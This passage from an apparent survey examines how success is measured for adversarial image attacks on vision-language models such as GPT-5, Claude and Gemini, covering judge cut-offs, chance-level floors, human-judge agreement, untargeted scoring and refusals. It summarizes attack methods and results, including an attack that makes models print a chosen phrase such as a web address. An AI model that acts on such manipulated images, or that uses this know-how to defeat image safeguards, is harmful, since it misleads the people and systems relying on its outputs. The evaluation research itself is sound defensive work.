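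The table averages the success rates of the four weak attacks (AttackVLM, AdvDiffVLM, SSA-CWA and AnyAttack), which Yuan and colleagues ran on only the first 100 image pairs. The last row gives FRA-Attack's rates on Gemma for comparison.

| Victims | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six commercial models | 5.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Five open-weight models, without Gemma | 6.0% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
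| Gemma-3-27B-it | 61.0% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B-it under FRA-Attack | 77.3% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 9.5% |

For most victims the floor is therefore about 5% at a cut-off of 0.3 and below 1% at 0.5. Individual rates on the commercial models range from 0% to 9% at 0.3, so a single weak attack on 100 images gives a poor estimate of the floor. The floor also varies between papers. In tests by Li and colleagues and by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, AttackVLM never scored above 4% at 0.3 on the commercial victims, although all three groups used GPT-4o as the judge. The weak attacks may also have a slight real effect, which would make these estimates of the floor a little too high.

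As with keyword rates, the floor matters mainly for weak attacks. An attack with an 8% success rate at a cut-off of 0.3 may have had no effect, while the same rate at a cut-off of 0.5 would be good evidence of an effect on almost any of these victim models.

Gemma-3-27B-it is the exception. At a cut-off of 0.3, attacks that failed on every other model score between 54% and 68% on it, so FRA-Attack's 77.3% is little evidence that the attack works. Even at 0.9, which the rubric reserves for closely matching descriptions, the weak attacks average 6.3% and FRA-Attack reaches only 9.5%. Gemma must often have given similar captions to two unrelated pictures, perhaps because it described both in the same vague terms or misread both in the same way. The ratings alone can't distinguish these cases, but reading a few dozen of the caption pairs would.

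No cut-off guarantees a low floor. At 0.5, the floor is under 1% on eleven other models but more than ten percentage points higher on Gemma, so it has to be measured on the same victim and the same image pairs as the attack.

### The case for 0.3 and the case for 0.5

The field has settled on two cut-offs, each used in its own line of papers. The last column of the table lists the other cut-offs for which a paper gives success rates.

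| Paper | Rule for success | Other cut-offs reported |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Above 0.3 | 0.4 to 0.9, for two attacks |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | At least 0.3 | 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, for their own attack |
| Yuan and colleagues | Above 0.5 | 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, for all attacks |
| Shahgir and colleagues | At least 0.5 | A plot over the whole scale |

Shahgir and colleagues attribute their rule to *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), which introduced PRAFAttack. Yuan and colleagues call 0.5 "conventional", while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe the 0.3 rule as following prior work. Both descriptions are fair, because different papers follow different conventions.

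The best argument for 0.3 is that the victim model writes the reference and rarely describes a picture the same way twice. A successful attack can therefore be rated 0.4 because the clean caption focused on the table and the other caption on the child. A strict cut-off counts such an attack as a failure. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also found that human verdicts agreed closely with the judge's at 0.3, but they tested no other cut-off. M-Attack's published results use 0.3, so later papers that keep it can compare their figures with the original ones.

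An argument for a cut-off of 0.5 is that the rubric requires the same subject only for scores of 0.5 and above. An answer about a dinner party shares a theme with a picture of a child eating cake, but few people would say that the attacker got the victim to describe that picture.

A second reason to set the cut-off at 0.5 is that it removes nearly all accidental matches on most victim models. The third is that 0.3 no longer clearly separates the best attacks. On Claude Opus 4.6, the four strong attacks in Yuan and colleagues' tests have success rates between 80.5% and 94.2% at 0.3. At 0.5 they range from 49.2% to 76.8%, which leaves more room for differences to show.

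A cut-off of 0.5 has the stronger case as a definition of what a targeted attack is meant to achieve, while 0.3 has better support as a match to human judgement, because someone has at least checked it. Neither cut-off transfers directly to another judge, since a more lenient judge effectively lowers it, as Shahgir and colleagues showed by comparing two judges. Researchers should therefore report the judge, rubric and cut-off together.

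Researchers should also choose the cut-off before they see the results. FRA-Attack's lead over M-Attack-V2 on Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 2 to 13 points depending on the cut-off, so someone who chose after seeing the ratings could pick the most flattering one. Yuan and colleagues guard against suspicion of this by reporting results at the other cut-offs for every attack.

### Reporting the curve or the mean

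Papers could report the success rate at every cut-off instead of choosing one. This needs no new queries, since the ratings already exist, and it takes little space when the judge uses only a few round values, because the curve then has only a few steps. The simplest version is a list of how many answers received each rating. From it, a reader can compute the mean and the success rate at any cut-off, whether success requires a rating above the cut-off or one at least equal to it.

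The curve supports a stronger claim than any single rate. If one attack's success rate is higher than another's at every cut-off, its lead does not depend on the choice of cut-off. The lead would also hold under a more lenient or harsher judge that ranked the answers in the same order, because that judge would only change the number attached to each cut-off. Shahgir and colleagues make nearly this claim for SPARK, whose advantage over random starting points held at almost all cut-offs when they averaged over six open-weight victims.

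When two curves cross, as those of AnyAttack and M-Attack do on Claude 3.5, the reader has to decide which part of the scale matters. One way to settle this is to compare the means. If the judge used the ratings 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the answers rated 0.3 or higher add 0.076 to AnyAttack's mean and 0.078 to M-Attack's. This is effectively a tie, which describes the result better than ranking either attack first. On Gemini-2.5-flash, M-Attack-V2 and FRA-Attack also have nearly equal means, 0.544 and 0.545, although their ranking changes as the cut-off rises.

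The mean score is the best candidate for ranking attacks by a single number without a cut-off, but it is hard to interpret. A mean of 0.3 could come from an attack that makes the victim describe the target perfectly on 30% of images and fails on the rest, or from one that always produces a loosely related answer. An operator whose system acts on the victim's output would worry about the first attack but perhaps not about the second. The mean also gives an increase from 0 to 0.1 the same weight as one from 0.4 to 0.5, although scores of 0 and 0.1 usually both indicate failure.

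Reporting both the mean rating and the success rates at several thresholds lets readers check one against the other. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report mean ratings of 0.55 on GPT-5 and 0.44 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 for VISTA-Victim. If ratings have one decimal place, the success rates in their threshold table imply a mean of at least 0.547 on GPT-5 and at most 0.434 on Claude. The reported GPT-5 mean is therefore possible only if nearly every answer received the lowest rating in its interval, while the Claude mean is slightly above the maximum. Ratings such as 0.45 could explain the excess, but it is odd for the same judge to round down on one victim and up on the other. The means and the threshold table may come from different runs, which readers could check with the raw ratings.

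## Human raters as the standard

In an early test on commercial assistants, people seem to have read the answers and judged whether the attack had worked. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, reported the 22% success rate against Bard, which Google later renamed Gemini, that Li and colleagues cite.

### The main-object rule

Dong and colleagues drew 100 images at random from the dataset of a 2017 competition on attacking image classifiers and altered them with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Their untargeted attack moved each image's embeddings in three surrogate encoders away from those of the original. They asked each assistant to describe the altered images and counted an attack as successful only if the assistant misidentified the main object. Invented details and mistakes about number, colour or background didn't count.

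| Victim | Success, unaltered images | Success, altered images | Refusals, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 0% | 22% | 5% |
| GPT-4V | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | 2% | 26% | 30% |
| ERNIE Bot (Baidu) | 4% | 86% | 0% |

The column for unaltered images gives the floor, which under this rule is the share of ordinary photographs whose main object the assistant gets wrong. The floor is at most 4%.

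Dong and colleagues don't say who read the answers, how many readers there were, or whether the readers knew which images had been altered. The researchers probably read the answers themselves. A reader who expects a mistake may look harder for one, though this can't explain a gap as wide as the one on ERNIE Bot.

Reading responses by hand also keeps samples small. To choose their surrogates, Dong and colleagues compared seven combinations of encoders on Bard with 20 images each. The combination they chose scored 20% and the runner-up 15%, a difference of one image.

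This is one of the "main object" rules that Li and colleagues criticized as poorly defined. Their objection is only partly right for the Bard study, whose rule lists the errors that don't count. The successes that Dong and colleagues print are also clear. Bard described a stone castle as two men, GPT-4V described a group of antelopes as hands, and ERNIE Bot described a cup of coffee as a watch. The competition's images also came with one class label each, so most of them have an obvious main object.

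But the rule doesn't cover answers that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. If an assistant calls a bald eagle "a large bird", a reader has to decide whether the answer is wrong or just less specific. Such decisions probably affected the results, because Dong and colleagues attributed the higher attack success rate against GPT-4V to its vague descriptions of images that Bing Chat refused to describe.

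Li and colleagues don't show how much bias the rule allowed. Measuring it would require two people to score the same answers independently, and neither group reports such a test. The objection is stronger for targeted attacks, where the target may be a busy photograph and the rater has to pick its main object. The keyword rate doesn't remove that choice, since someone still has to pick the keywords.

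### Three annotators against GPTScore

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested their judge against people more carefully. They used VISTA-Proxy, the version of their attack that never queries the victim, and collected three assistants' answers to 100 altered images each. Three annotators who had not seen the judge's verdicts independently decided whether each answer matched the intended target, and their majority vote became the label. The judge used its usual cut-off of 0.3.

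| Victim | Success rate, people | Success rate, GPTScore | Same verdict | Cohen's kappa | Adjusted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 93% | 95% | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79% | 81% | 94% | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62% | 64% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| All 300 answers | 77.7% | 79.3% | 93.7% | 0.81 | 0.87 |

These figures are enough to calculate the judge's errors in each direction. Across all 300 answers, the judge and people disagreed on 19, and the judge accepted five more answers than people did (238 against 233). So the judge accepted 12 answers that people rejected and rejected 7 that they accepted. The same calculation works for each victim model.

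| Victim | Both accept | Only GPTScore accepts | Only people accept | Both reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77 | 4 | 2 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59 | 5 | 3 | 33 |
| All 300 answers | 226 | 12 | 7 | 55 |

The judge accepted 12 of the 67 answers that people rejected (18%) and rejected 7 of the answers that people accepted (3%). These errors largely cancel out, so the success rates differ by only 1.7 points although the verdicts differ on 6.3% of the answers. A split of 12 to 7 could easily arise by chance, so the sample doesn't show that the judge is too lenient overall. It does show that the judge is much better at recognizing successes than failures.

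### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither looks at the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let $p_o$ be the share of answers on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree if their verdicts were unrelated but each kept the same acceptance rate. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On GPT-5, people accepted 92% of the answers and the judge 93%. Unrelated verdicts would both be "success" on 0.92 × 0.93 = 0.8556 of the answers and both "failure" on 0.08 × 0.07 = 0.0056, so

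$$p_e = 0.8612, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.95 - 0.8612}{1 - 0.8612} = \frac{0.0888}{0.1388} \approx 0.64$$

On Claude Sonnet 4.6, where failures are more common, chance agreement is 0.53. The judge's 92% agreement gives a kappa of 0.83, higher than on GPT-5 although the raw agreement is lower.

The adjusted figure, called the prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), removes the effect of a lopsided sample. It sets chance agreement at one half, as if each rater had accepted half of the answers. The formula then simplifies to

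$$\mathrm{PABAK} = \frac{p_o - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 2p_o - 1$$

which for GPT-5 is 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.90. PABAK is therefore just the raw agreement on a different scale, and it tells the reader nothing that the 95% doesn't.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy attribute the lower kappa on GPT-5 to the high success rate there, which raises chance agreement, and cite the 0.90 as reassurance. Their arithmetic is right, but the 0.90 is weak reassurance. A judge that called every answer a success would agree with people 92% of the time on GPT-5 and have a PABAK of 0.84, the same as the real judge's on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its kappa would be 0, because it can't tell successes from failures.

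The kappa of 0.64 is also imprecise, since it depends on very few failures. People rejected only eight GPT-5 answers, and the judge accepted three of them. If the judge had rejected one of those three, kappa would have been 0.73.

The 95% means that the judge's success rate for this attack on GPT-5 is about right. Kappa shows that the judge does better than one that ignores the answers. Eight answers are too few to determine how well the judge catches failures on GPT-5.

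### What the 300 answers leave open

All 300 answers come from one strong attack. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy didn't have people rate the answers to M-Attack, FOA-Attack or the older methods, or to VISTA-Victim, the version with the highest success rates. Like the floor, a judge's errors matter most for weak attacks. If people accept a share $s$ of an attack's answers, the judge misses a share $m$ of those, and it wrongly accepts a share $f$ of the rest, then the reported rate is

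$$\mathrm{ASR} = s(1-m) + (1-s)f$$

In the human check, the judge missed 3% of the attempts that people counted as successes ($m$) and wrongly counted 18% of the failures as successes ($f$). If the same error rates held for an attack with a 10% success rate according to human raters, the judge would report about 26%.

The 18% and the 93.7% agreement clearly don't hold for the weakest attacks, because AttackVLM scored between 0% and 4% on the same three victim models. This is probably because a strong attack's failures often describe something loosely related to the target, while when a weak attack fails, the model usually just describes the source image. Neither figure can therefore be carried over to another attack.

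Success rates are most doubtful for weak and middling attacks, such as M-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the judge counts 9% of attempts as successes. If the judge wrongly accepted 5% of M-Attack's failures, about half of those successes would be false. VISTA-Proxy would still lead, because false successes would inflate the weaker attack's rate more.

The annotators also answered only one yes/no question, whether the answer matched the intended target, and they seem to have interpreted it generously. On GPT-5 they accepted 92 answers, but only 35 of the 100 matched at least two of the target's three keywords. On Gemini 3.5 Flash the figures were 79 and 26, and on Claude Sonnet 4.6 they were 62 and 24. If both measures used the same answers, at least 148 of the 233 accepted answers matched one keyword or none.

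Some of these may be good descriptions that the keyword matcher missed. But the matcher also accepts implied keywords, so many of them are probably vague answers like B in the earlier example.

Nobody asked the annotators whether they would recognize the target picture from the answer, and they might well have accepted fewer answers under that test. The check therefore supports 0.3 as the cut-off that matches a generous reading of "matches the target". At 0.5, VISTA-Victim's success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 falls to 31%, half the share that people accepted for VISTA-Proxy, so a judge with that cut-off would probably often disagree with the same annotators. That would count against 0.5 only if the generous reading is the right one. If the annotators had rated each answer on a scale, as the judge does, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy could have looked for the cut-off that best fits human ratings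 under either reading.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy list the human success rates beside the judge's rates for four caption prompts and conclude that all four stay close to human evaluation. The human verdicts can't support this comparison, because the raters read only the answers to "Describe this image." The other three prompts produced new answers that only the judge scored.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also do not say whether the annotators saw the target picture or only text about it. An annotator who saw the picture could notice that the victim had misread it, which the judge could not do. An annotator who worked from the victim's caption would miss the same errors as the judge, which would inflate their agreement.

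### A labeller that was not human

In a heading, *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) describes its judge as calibrated "against a human labeller", but the labeller was Claude Opus 4.7, a language model made by Anthropic. The heading is misleading, though the paper names the model openly. The attack tries to make small open models print a chosen phrase, such as a web address. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rates how far each answer departs from the answer to the clean image and how much of the phrase it contains.

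Claude rated 100 pairs of answers without seeing DeepSeek's verdicts. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for neighbouring ratings, was 0.64 for departure from the clean answer. Kappa for the phrase was 0.77 after Liu and Lao added ten more cases.

These figures measure agreement between two language models. Models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes, so they could agree often even where a person would disagree with both. Liu and Lao also conclude that their reported rates for the phrase are, if anything, too low, because DeepSeek missed two borderline cases that Claude accepted, but this follows only if Claude was right about them.

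Kappa depends mostly on the ten added cases because almost every other verdict is "no", the reverse of the GPT-5 problem. Only 50 of the study's 6,615 pairs contained anything related to the phrase, so a random hundred would include about one. Liu and Lao took the added cases from a collection of successful attacks that a human reviewer had confirmed. They describe that collection as a subset of the answers DeepSeek had accepted, which would make agreement on those cases nearly automatic.

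### Why factual answers are easier to grade

Judges do much better when they grade answers to factual questions. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini to decide whether answers to visual questions were correct. They compared it with a person who graded 300 answers without seeing its verdicts. The two agreed on 99.0% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.98. In all three disagreements the judge rejected an answer that the person accepted, so it accepted none of the 147 answers that the person marked wrong. GPTScore, by comparison, accepted 12 of the 67 answers that people rejected.

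The sample explains part of the difference. Almost half of the 300 answers were wrong, so the check tested the judge about equally on failures and successes. Chance agreement is therefore close to one half, and kappa and PABAK are both 0.98. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy could have balanced their sample in the same way by adding answers to weak attacks and unaltered images.

Most of the difference, though, comes from the task. The judge in Khanmohammadi and colleagues' study receives the question, the image and the benchmark's correct answer, and returns yes or no. The question determines what the answer has to contain, and the correct answer is usually short. On the one benchmark of the three that asks only yes/no questions, the judge and the human rater agreed on every item.

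A free-form description has no single correct answer to score against. Dong and colleagues ran into this problem when designing a second attack on Bard, which trained the altered image against surrogate models that write text. They pushed the surrogates towards a wrong sentence instead of away from the right one, because an image has many correct descriptions and a model steered away from one could produce another. A grader must also decide how much of the scene a description has to get right, a decision that isn't needed when the correct answer is a single word such as "blue".

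In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two annotators independently rated 150 examples. They agreed less on whether two texts meant the same thing (kappa 0.63) than on whether a text contained a hallucination (0.79), though the comparison is loose because kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. Sameness of meaning is close to what GPTScore measures. On that question, the automatic judge's kappa with the two annotators was 0.68 and 0.64, about the same as their agreement with each other.

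*MMPCBench* (2026), which tests whether multimodal models point out flaws in their input, shows a similar limit. Its three graduate annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.76. The combined verdict of three model judges matched the annotators' majority verdict on 78% of the answers, far below the 99% for factual questions.

Raters also differ in strictness. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators agreed on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled, then labelled separate sets. The model judges agreed less with one annotator than with the other. One judge, GPT-5.2, rejected 12 claims that the lower-agreement annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied a stricter rule to overstated claims. The gap may partly reflect the different claims each annotator labelled, but some apparent judge errors may be differences in strictness.

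Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report no agreement rate among their three annotators, so the 19 disagreements between the annotators and the judge are hard to interpret. If the annotators were unanimous on those 19 answers, the judge was probably wrong. If they split two to one on most of them, the judge did about as well as another person would have. Answer B could easily divide three people, but a majority label would record it simply as a success or a failure. Publishing the three votes for each answer would show whether the annotators were unanimous or split.

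## Answers that are wrong, vague or refused

An untargeted attack succeeds when the victim's answer no longer describes the source image. If $r_i$ is now a correct description of the source, the inequality in the general formula turns round:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{untargeted}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[S\big(f(x_i^{\mathrm{adv}}, p),\, r_i\big) < \tau\big]$$

Accidental successes are much more common under the untargeted rule because almost any misreading counts, whereas a victim model that misreads a photograph for ordinary reasons will rarely produce the one target a targeted attacker chose. If a victim model gets one photograph in five wrong without any attack, an attack that does nothing will score 20% under the untargeted rule.

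### Errors on unaltered images

Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, measured this baseline on five commercial assistants. They gave each assistant an image and the name of its true class, and asked it to return 1 if the image completely matched the class and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o accepted the right class for 77.1% of the unaltered images, and the five assistants averaged 79.2%.

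The table compares those rates with the rates after MI, an attack from 2018, and after GGS, the gradient-guided sampling attack that Niu and colleagues introduced. The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

| Assistant | Right class accepted, unaltered | After MI | After GGS | Raw error under GGS | Drop caused by GGS (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.1% | 77.0% | 43.1% | 56.9% | 34.0 |
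| GPT-4o mini | 84.0% | 77.3% | 37.8% | 62.2% | 46.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.6% | 81.8% | 61.1% | 38.9% | 24.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80.9% | 76.5% | 55.7% | 44.3% | 25.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3% | 61.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 28.3 |
| Average | 79.2% | 74.7% | 47.5% | 52.5% | 31.6 |

GPT-4o rejected the right class on 23.0% of MI's images, but it had already done so on 22.9% of the unaltered ones, so its raw error rate is a poor measure of attack success. On average, the raw error rate overstates MI's effect almost sixfold (25.3% against a 4.5-point drop in accuracy) and GGS's by about two thirds. It also makes Claude 3.5 Sonnet look weaker than GPT-4o under GGS, although GPT-4o lost more correct answers.

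Niu and colleagues avoid the problem by publishing acceptance rates with a row for unaltered images, so a reader can subtract. Let $a$ be the share of images the victim gets right before the attack and $b$ the share afterwards. The drop is $a-b$. An evaluator can also discard the images that the victim got wrong before the attack and compute the rate over the rest:

$$\frac{\text{right before, wrong after}}{\text{right before}} \;\ge\; \frac{a-b}{a}$$

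The two sides are equal if the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one. For GGS on GPT-4o, the right side is 34.0/77.1, or 44%. The correction is the same as for the keyword floor, with the clean error rate as the floor.

Discarding the images the victim initially gets wrong doesn't remove all of its own errors if its answers vary between calls. Suppose a victim is always right on 70% of the images, right half the time on 20%, and always wrong on 10%. It gets about 80% right on the first call. If the evaluator keeps only those images and asks again without any attack, the victim will get about 5 of every 80 wrong, so an attack with no effect would still score about 6%. The drop in accuracy doesn't have this problem, because with such an attack the accuracy before and after would both average 80%.

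The baseline error rate also depends on the question the evaluator asks. Dong and colleagues judged whether an assistant had misidentified the main object, and found errors on at most 4% of unaltered images. Niu and colleagues' assistants rejected the labels of between 14% and 32% of unaltered images. Image-classification labels are often narrow, such as a single breed of dog, and the prompt told the assistant to be strict, so an assistant could reject the label of a dog that it would have described correctly. Niu and colleagues also tested image-labelling services from four Chinese companies. Tencent's got only 47.0% of the unaltered images right, so an attack with no effect on it would have a raw error rate of 53%.

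### Closed and open questions

A question that contains the right answer may also help the victim model. Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026) tested this in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* by asking two questions about the same altered images. The closed question was "Is this image a photo of {true label}? Yes or No?", and "No" counted as a successful attack. The open question was "What is the main object in this image?", and the attack succeeded if Claude 3.5 judged that the answer named neither the true label nor a synonym.

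The test used 100 images, so each percentage point is one image. Each cell gives the closed rate, then the open rate. PIA is the paper's own attack, which tilts and stretches the image in many ways while computing the alteration. PIA-Mix combines it with SID, an earlier attack, and the last row adds two older techniques.

| Attack | Qwen2-VL | Claude 3.5 | GPT-4o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
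| SIA | 83 / 70 | 49 / 68 | 40 / 54 | 57.3 / 64.0 |
| SID | 85 / 72 | 54 / 72 | 39 / 54 | 59.3 / 66.0 |
| PIA | 87 / 73 | 56 / 76 | 43 / 58 | 62.0 / 69.0 |
| PIA-Mix | 89 / 79 | 59 / 79 | 50 / 67 | 66.0 / 75.0 |
| DI-TI-PIA-Mix | 91 / 81 | 61 / 82 | 57 / 75 | 69.6 / 79.3 |

Asking the open question instead of the closed one raised the success rate of all ten attacks, by 17 to 21 points on Claude 3.5 and by 13 to 18 on GPT-4o. On Qwen2-VL it lowered the rate by 10 to 14 points. As a result, the strongest attack's success rate is 30 points higher on Qwen2-VL than on Claude 3.5 under the closed question, but one point lower under the open one. The order of the attacks is much more stable, and PIA-Mix beats PIA under both questions on every victim model.

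Liang and colleagues conclude that their attack also works when the victim model has to describe the image freely. That is probably true, but the higher success rates on open-ended prompts aren't evidence that the attack works better there, because the table has no row for unaltered images. If the true label is a species of bird, a strict judge would count "a bird" as a successful attack even on the original photograph, because it isn't a synonym for the label. The closed-ended rates need a baseline too. If the clean error rates that Niu and colleagues measured applied here, correcting for them would reduce SIA's success rate from 40% to 22% on GPT-4o and from 49% to 25% on Claude 3.5. Liang and colleagues' wording is milder, so the real correction is probably smaller.

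A victim model's bias toward "yes" or "no" also distorts scores on closed questions. A victim that always answers "No" would give every attack a 100% success rate. Asking about a wrong label for each image would show whether the victim's answers depend on the image, but neither group did this.

### Searching for a fixed word

Closed questions are popular partly because a program can score them by looking for one word. An evaluator can tell the victim model to reply with a fixed label, such as "[match]" or "[mismatch]", and search the reply for it. Without the brackets, a simple search for "match" would also find it inside "mismatch".

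The evaluator still has to decide how to score a reply that contains neither "[match]" nor "[mismatch]". Counting every reply without "[match]" as a success credits the attack for refusals and formatting mistakes, while counting only "[mismatch]" makes those replies failures. Niu and colleagues' prompt tries to prevent such replies by requiring a verdict even for a blank image. This simplifies scoring, but a victim model that would otherwise have said it couldn't tell must now accept or reject the label, and a rejection looks like a misreading.

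Asking a victim model whether an image and its caption match can also cause a correct answer to be scored as an error. *On Success and Simplicity* asks this question after replacing one word of the caption and changing the image's pixels by at most 2/255. If the attack swaps "dog" for "cat", a victim that reports a mismatch has read both the image and the caption correctly. The attack's success rates were 72.8% on GPT-4.1 Nano, 56.4% on GPT-5.4 and 45.2% on GPT-5.5.

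How often this happens is unclear. The replacement words have an average similarity of 0.95 to the originals, which suggests mild changes, although words with different meanings can also have similar embeddings. In the same paper's tests on a CLIP retrieval model, altering only the text broke 29.2% of the model's correct matches, while altering only the image broke 8.3%. The altered text may therefore cause most of the effect on the assistants as well. Testing them on the altered caption with the original image, and on the original pair, would help to check this, but the tables for the assistants include neither control.

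### Losing the source without reaching the target

An evaluator can reuse GPTScore with the source caption as the reference instead of asking a question with a known answer. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated its method, MPCAttack, by having each victim model caption the source, target and altered images in at most 20 words. A targeted attack succeeded if the altered image's caption scored above 0.5 against the target caption, and an untargeted attack succeeded if it scored below 0.5 against the source caption.

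Each cell gives the targeted success rate and then the untargeted one, on 1,000 images.

| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 0.1 / 7.4 | 0.1 / 5.1 | 0.1 / 36.1 | 0.2 / 5.5 |
| AnyAttack | 0.8 / 13.4 | 0.8 / 7.6 | 0.4 / 42.2 | 0.4 / 12.2 |
| M-Attack | 57.6 / 91.7 | 67.6 / 88.7 | 3.5 / 53.2 | 49.2 / 81.3 |
| FOA-Attack | 63.9 / 93.0 | 69.3 / 90.7 | 7.3 / 61.8 | 50.4 / 85.0 |
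| MPCAttack | 78.4 / 98.7 | 88.0 / 99.2 | 8.2 / 66.7 | 78.9 / 97.6 |

Chain of Attack almost never reached the target, yet its untargeted rate on Claude 3.5 was 36.1%. Claude may caption the same photograph differently from one call to the next, or its captions may describe the altered pixels. Scoring two captions of each unaltered source against each other would distinguish these explanations, but Li, Xu and colleagues don't report such a test. If Chain of Attack's rate is the floor, correcting for it lowers M-Attack's rate on Claude from 53.2% to 27% and MPCAttack's from 66.7% to 48%. On the other three assistants the floor is at most 7.4%, so the correction makes little difference.

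On Claude, MPCAttack's untargeted success rate exceeds its targeted success rate by 58.5 points, so for most images Claude's caption resembled neither the source nor the target. The attack would seem to largely work on Claude if a paper reported only the untargeted rate, and to barely affect it if the paper reported only the targeted rate.

A more lenient judge raises the targeted success rate but lowers the untargeted rate, because fewer answers fall below the cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6 makes a targeted test stricter and an untargeted test easier to pass. At 0.5, the untargeted rule also accepts answers that share the source's general theme, which the rubric places in the 0.3–0.5 band.

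The untargeted success rate also depends on the reference text. For photographs from Flickr30K, Li, Xu and colleagues compared the answers with human captions instead of the victim's own. Chain of Attack's untargeted rate rose from 5.1% to 15.7% on GPT-5 and from 36.1% to 51.4% on Claude. M-Attack scored 51.6% on Claude in the same test, so there is no sign that it did more than Chain of Attack, which had almost no targeted effect.

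One test of MPCAttack used yes/no questions from MME, a benchmark for multimodal models, and kept only those whose correct answer was "yes". A victim model that could not recognise anything in the image and guessed at random would still be right half the time, so even a perfect untargeted attack might score only 50%. MPCAttack scored 48.9% on GPT-4o and 45.0% on GPT-5, while it scored nearly 99% or more when the judge compared captions. The two tests used different images, and the lower rates don't necessarily mean that the attack was weaker.

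### Vague answers

Answer C from the earlier example ("A blurry abstract pattern.") is a failure for a targeted attack and a success for an untargeted one. Vague answers like this are common. Li and colleagues, who introduced M-Attack, reported the share of vague answers among the failures of three earlier attacks.

| Victim | AttackVLM | AnyAttack | SSA-CWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6% | 13% | 21% |
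| Claude 3.5 | 11% | 13% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 45% | 76% | 75% |

They summarize this as around 20%, which is close to the median of the nine figures. The mean is 32%, and the differences between victims are more informative than either number. Li and colleagues conclude that the victim detects something unusual in the image but can't interpret it.

A vague answer can still describe the source image, though, so counting words like "blurry" is a poor substitute for comparing the answer with the source. Under AnyAttack, 76% of Gemini 2.0's failed answers were vague, but Li, Xu and colleagues found an untargeted success rate of only 12.2% for the same attack and victim. On Claude 3.5, 13% of failed answers were vague and the untargeted success rate was 42.2%, so the two measures rank the victims in opposite orders. The two groups used different images and possibly different prompts, which may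 explain part of this. An answer such as "A blurry photo of a bird on a branch" would count as vague while still describing the source, and a 20-word limit might remove "blurry" but keep "bird".

### Refusals

Commercial assistants sometimes decline to describe an image. In the early test on Bard, the attack succeeded on 22% of images and Bard refused 5%. If the 22% is a share of all the images, there are three ways to report it. With $s$ for the share of successes and $q$ for the share of refusals, they are

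$$s, \qquad \frac{s}{1-q}, \qquad s+q$$

An attack success rate can count refusals as failures, leave them out, or count them as successes. In one study, these three methods give rates of 22%, 23% and 27% for Bard, and 26%, 37% and 56% for Bing Chat, which refused 30% of the images.

Whether a refusal should count as a success depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who alters a photograph so that a model can't describe the person in it may be satisfied with a refusal, but an attacker who wants the model to repeat something false has failed if it refuses. Reporting refusals separately lets readers decide how to count them, and shows when an attack's apparent success is due to the model's tendency to refuse.

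That choice is often implicit in the rules in this section. The table shows how each rule would probably treat answer C and a refusal such as "I can't help with this image."

| Rule | Answer C | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords or GPTScore against the target | Failure | Failure |
| Chain of Attack's three categories | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GPTScore below 0.5 against the source caption | Success | Success |
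| Open question, with a judge looking for the true label | Success | Success |
| Closed question, where "No" is a success | Success, if the victim who sees only a pattern says "No" | Failure |

Refusals can also cause false successes in targeted tests. If the victim model refuses to caption both the clean target image and the altered image, the two texts will be nearly identical, and a judge given only the texts could rate their similarity close to 1. Evaluators should remove such pairs before scoring.

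### Separate scales for disruption and injection

Liu and Lao argue that one success rate can't describe both disruption and injection. In VisInject, their attempt to make small models print a chosen phrase, the judge therefore rates the two effects on separate scales.

| Scale | Levels |
|---|---|
| Disruption: how far the answer departs from the clean answer | None, slight, substantial, complete |
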